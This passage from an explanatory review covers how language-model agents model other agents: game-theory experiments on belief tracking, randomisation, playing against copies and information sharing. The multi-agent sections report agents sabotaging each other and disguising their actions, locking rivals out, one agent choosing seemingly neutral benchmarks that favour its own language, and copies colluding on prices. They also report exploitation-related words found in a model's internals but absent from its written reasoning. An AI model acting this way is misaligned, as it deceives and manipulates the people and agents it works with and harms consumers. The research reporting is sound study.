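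Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. An agent that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The agent's error fell steadily as the researchers moved its model closer to the players' recorded behaviour.

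Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions, which can be tiny even when the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They measure error by the ranking instead, and prove that a very small mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the world, can leave an agent with a reward function almost unrelated to the real one.

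The discounting result follows from a known ambiguity. If every state s is given an arbitrary number Φ(s), adding γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which behaviour is best for a person with discount factor γ, because the additions cancel out over time. An agent that assumes γ is 0.99 therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the reward includes these additions. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.98, the additions no longer cancel, leaving 0.01 × Φ(s′) at each step. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the agent may wrongly infer that the person gets a reward of 10 every time they enter it.

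The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they assume different amounts of prior knowledge about the reward. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the agent had the full reward function except for one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't add arbitrary terms. Skalse and Abate let the reward be almost any function, and they acknowledge that ruling out some functions in advance could avoid their worst cases. It is hard to rule out enough of them without also excluding what the person wants. Learning the person's biases from the same behaviour isn't a general solution either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

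## Checking how language models read other AI agents

A language model that does badly against another agent may have misjudged that agent, but its score alone isn't enough to tell. A model that defects against tit-for-tat may have mistaken it for an agent that always defects, or may have identified it correctly and defected anyway. A model may also read its co-player well but choose so predictably that an opponent can exploit it. To distinguish these faults, researchers have to measure the model's predictions separately from its actions.

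### Tit-for-tat identified, then misidentified

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a model's belief about its co-player while the model was reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. It played 250 games of prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed programs. Each game had 30 rounds and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt did not name the game or the programs, and it showed only the ten most recent rounds.

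After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it which of the five programs it was facing and what it would do next. The table compares its answers before any reasoning with those at the end:

| Co-player | Identified correctly: before | Identified correctly: after | Probability of best action: before | Probability of best action: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
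| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model rarely recognised the random and grim players, but it usually chose the best action against them. It tends to defect when unsure, and defecting is right against a random player or a grim player that has already seen a defection. The model's score against the grim player overstates how well it did, because the score leaves out the payoff lost by provoking that player in the first place.

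Reasoning made the model's choices worse only when its co-player was tit-for-tat. The model identified the wrong program in nearly half of these rounds, and in 94.6% of those cases the right answer had appeared earlier in its reasoning. In one round, the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat, but it reread one of its own earlier defections and reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

The 94.6% figure probably overstates how firmly the model had identified its co-player. Its answer was already tit-for-tat about half the time before it began to reason, and because there was a check after every sentence, even a briefly correct answer counts. The figure still shows that the model usually had the right hypothesis available and dropped it.

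Some of the wrong answers were also reasonable. As in the earlier 30-round example, the model's own defections could make tit-for-tat look like always-defect when the last ten rounds were all mutual defections. The average probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

Even an agent that can't tell these programs apart has a reason to test them. Under the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that returns to cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 if it defects until the end. The test described earlier (cooperate once, then defect and watch) loses the agent 1 point if the co-player always defects. It raises the agent's expected score if the agent gives tit-for-tat a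 probability above about 22%.

The model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it defects. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined its intermediate layers for words it was inclined to produce. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared there but never in the written reasoning. This criterion is loose, since a word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates at any position. All the results come from one medium-sized model playing against programs that never learned.

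### Conflicting instructions mistaken for sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents that misread each other's goals. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, working on separate machines. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At the start, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

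All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, protect their own and disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- No settlement within the four hours.

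Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Mythos 5 didn't always avoid the conflict, since in some of its runs one agent locked the others out and later reversed this.

An agent whose work keeps disappearing can't tell from that alone whether another agent is hostile or following a different instruction. If it assumes hostility and retaliates, it gives the other agents the same reason to think it is hostile. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. They then apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

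However, a wrong opponent model can't explain the whole conflict. The program could end up in only one language, so agents that understood each other perfectly would still have had to choose one or stop. An agent can also use its understanding of the others to pursue its own goal. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The others accepted the result and gave up their own assignments.

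Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents no shared manager. It inferred the agents' beliefs from what they wrote and did, without the separate measurements that Tirapongprasert and colleagues made.

Agents working for different people can also fail as a group without misreading anyone. *Worse Together* (2026) compared using one agent per user with using a single coordinator in four simulated environments. The separate agents often did worse, but the size and direction of the difference depended on the model and the environment. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work and requests that never reached or influenced the intended agent. A poor group result is therefore weak evidence of a wrong opponent model unless researchers also check what each agent believed.

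### A source that lies and a source that knows more

Anthropic tested more directly whether an agent can learn whom to trust. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but Anthropic never warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

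Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally performed more like a listener that excludes the liar as soon as the contradictions identify it. But the scouts followed scripts, so the test doesn't show how a listener would cope with a liar that adapts to avoid detection.

A second test penalised the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents discussed which of two options to choose, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

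The agents had to volunteer what they knew, and the others had to take a lone informant seriously. Making an agent generally more sceptical might help it against the lying scout, but would make this second problem worse. The agent needs to estimate each source's reliability separately, based on that source's record and what the source could know.

### Correct beliefs that don't lead to good actions

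An accurate opponent model helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for failures to do so in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. In their main test, a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the randomly drawn payoffs and the history of play, and the model had to reply with a single letter.

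They estimated the model's belief about the opponent by asking the model and by using a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the opponent's real probabilities from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's own statements.

In about 95% of 1,000 games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. This percentage includes very small gains, such as from always taking the best action instead of taking it 99% of the time, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap in earnings between choosing at random and playing the true best response. A best response to the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

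One objection is that the probe was trained on the right answers, so it shows that the information was present, not that the model had formed a belief. A similar formula trained only on the game record did almost as well as the probe on this task. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same shortfall when they used the beliefs the models stated in words, which don't depend on a probe.

Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When the best response to the probe's estimate was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but the probability was much lower when the label was B. The preference for A remained when B was listed first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

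Newer models did better. Best-responding to its own stated beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, mostly lost the letter bias. The 95% result therefore describes older open-weight models answering without written reasoning, not current models in general.

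Written reasoning seems to make a model more likely to act on its belief about the other agent, which helps only if the belief is right. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model usually cooperated with tit-for-tat after identifying it, but it defected when its reasoning led it to identify the wrong program.

The models also got worse at updating their beliefs as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's belief about the opponent's type with the change that Bayes' rule required. For beliefs decoded from the open-weight models, the correlation between actual and required changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's updates also became too small. The decline was slower for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this was measured from the beliefs they stated. The opponents in these games never changed their policies, but an agent that reacts less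 and less to new evidence will be slow to notice when a co-player does.

### Choices that an opponent can predict

Some games require an agent to be unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) tested language models on one such game, an uneven version of matching pennies. The matcher gets k if both players show heads, 2 if both show tails and 1 if the coins differ. The mismatcher gets 2 if the coins differ and 1 if they match. Foster set k at 2, 4 or 8.

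In equilibrium, the matcher has to show heads exactly half the time, even when a large k makes heads tempting. Suppose it shows heads with probability p. The mismatcher earns 2 − p by showing heads and 1 + p by showing tails. These are equal only when p is 1/2, so at any other p the mismatcher has a better side to pick. By a similar calculation, the mismatcher should show heads with probability 1/k.

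Foster tested three open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each and three commercial ones. As the matcher, all six showed heads in at least 95% of replies when k was 8 and they wrote out their reasoning. People in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. A mismatcher that expects this can always show tails and earn nearly 2 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5.

The models often calculated the right probabilities but did not use them to choose an action. Every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 included a calculation of the equilibrium, followed by an argument for a single action. One Gemma reply included the statement that equilibrium play meant flipping a coin, but its final answer was heads, with the explanation that it had to pick something.

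They also had trouble following a given probability. When Foster told them to choose one option with probability 1/4, for example, the models that reasoned almost always chose the likelier option. Showing them their previous choices helped them get the proportions right, but at 50–50, five of the six models then switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. An opponent could therefore guess the next choice from the last one.

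Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number. To measure how exploitable they were, Foster picked the opponent's best action using half of a model's replies to each prompt and calculated what it would earn against the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff:

| Model | Opponent's gain without randomiser | Opponent's gain with randomiser | Decisions using it when k was 4 or 8 |
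|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma remained exploitable, mainly because it rarely used the tool when the prizes were uneven. Nemotron used the tool often but still chose the wrong probabilities as the mismatcher. Without the tool and with k at 8, Nemotron showed heads 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% at equilibrium. A matcher that always showed heads against it would have earned about 4.3 instead of 1.9.

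These were one-off decisions with imaginary money, and no real opponent tried to learn from them. An opponent would also need to see the model's choices under similar prompts. Unlike the opponents in the work on shaping language-model agents, it wouldn't need to train against the model for long or influence its learning.

### Playing against copies

Predictability matters more when many people use the same model. Foster compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, treating each reply as the choice of a separate copy. Two copies of Gemma playing as the matcher with k at 8 made the same choice 98% of the time, even with the randomiser available. In equilibrium they would agree half the time. An opponent that learned to beat one copy could therefore use the same method on the others.

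Similar behaviour can also hurt agents that are trying to cooperate. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a simple remedy, giving each agent a different number, in groups of nine agents running the same model. Groups of Sol, an OpenAI model, completed an average of 6.00 tasks without extra input, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The improvement therefore came from the differences between the agents' inputs. Gemini improved in the same way, but Haiku chose the same option whatever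 numbers it received.

Copies can also coordinate at other people's expense. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

An agent might behave differently if it knows it faces a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a 20-round, two-player version of the shared-pot game described earlier. Each player had 10 points a round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. A model that expects its copy to make the same choices should contribute more, because each point it contributes would effectively return 1.6 points to it.

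The results didn't fit that prediction. In the first experiment, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. Telling models they faced themselves changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Except for Llama, models instructed to put their own payoff first generally gave more when told they faced themselves, but models instructed to serve the common good tended to give less.

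The effect was smaller when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer reminded the models whom they faced. In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together. When instructed to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it knew it faced itself, whereas before it had contributed less.

The description clearly affected play in many of these games, often from the first round, before the models had seen how their co-players behaved. But the direction of the effect depended on the model, the instructions and the set-up. Long and Teplica didn't measure what the models predicted their co-players would do, so we can't tell from the contributions whether the description changed those predictions or something else. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

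### When better information makes the outcome worse

If wrong beliefs are the problem, giving agents accurate information about each other should help. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this in November with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model traded with copies of itself, and each copy was told to maximise its own gain.

In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two resources. With partial information, each knew which resource the other valued more. With full information, each knew exactly how much the other valued both. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers submitted prices once, at the same time. Partial information gave the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, and full information gave the exact figures. The table shows the total gains as a percentage of the maximum available:

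| Game | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In trade, full information helped the two models in the table that had been missing good exchanges, but the two already close to the maximum did worse. Erdogan and colleagues found that several models with full information made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. An agent with exact information about how much its counterpart values a deal can work out how much to demand before the counterpart would be better off refusing.

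Bargaining over a single item gave similarly mixed results. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split of the gains. Being told the other side's exact value or cost raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

A made-up auction with one buyer and one seller shows how informed agents can lose a good trade. The item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. They trade at the midpoint of their prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price. If each knows only their own figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller ask for 50, so they trade at 60 and each gains 20. If each also knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 45, expecting the seller to accept a small profit, while the seller asks for 75, expecting the same of the buyer, so they don't trade and neither gains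 anything.

Each agent has an accurate model of what the other wants but wrongly expects the other to give way, as the two LOLA agents do in the tandem game.

These experiments don't show that an agent is better off knowing less than its counterpart. A single agent that decides optimally can't lose from private information, because it can ignore the information. Erdogan and colleagues informed both sides at once, so each agent's counterpart also had more to exploit. They also scored total gains, or how evenly the two sides shared them, and in trade an agent could earn more for itself while lowering the total.
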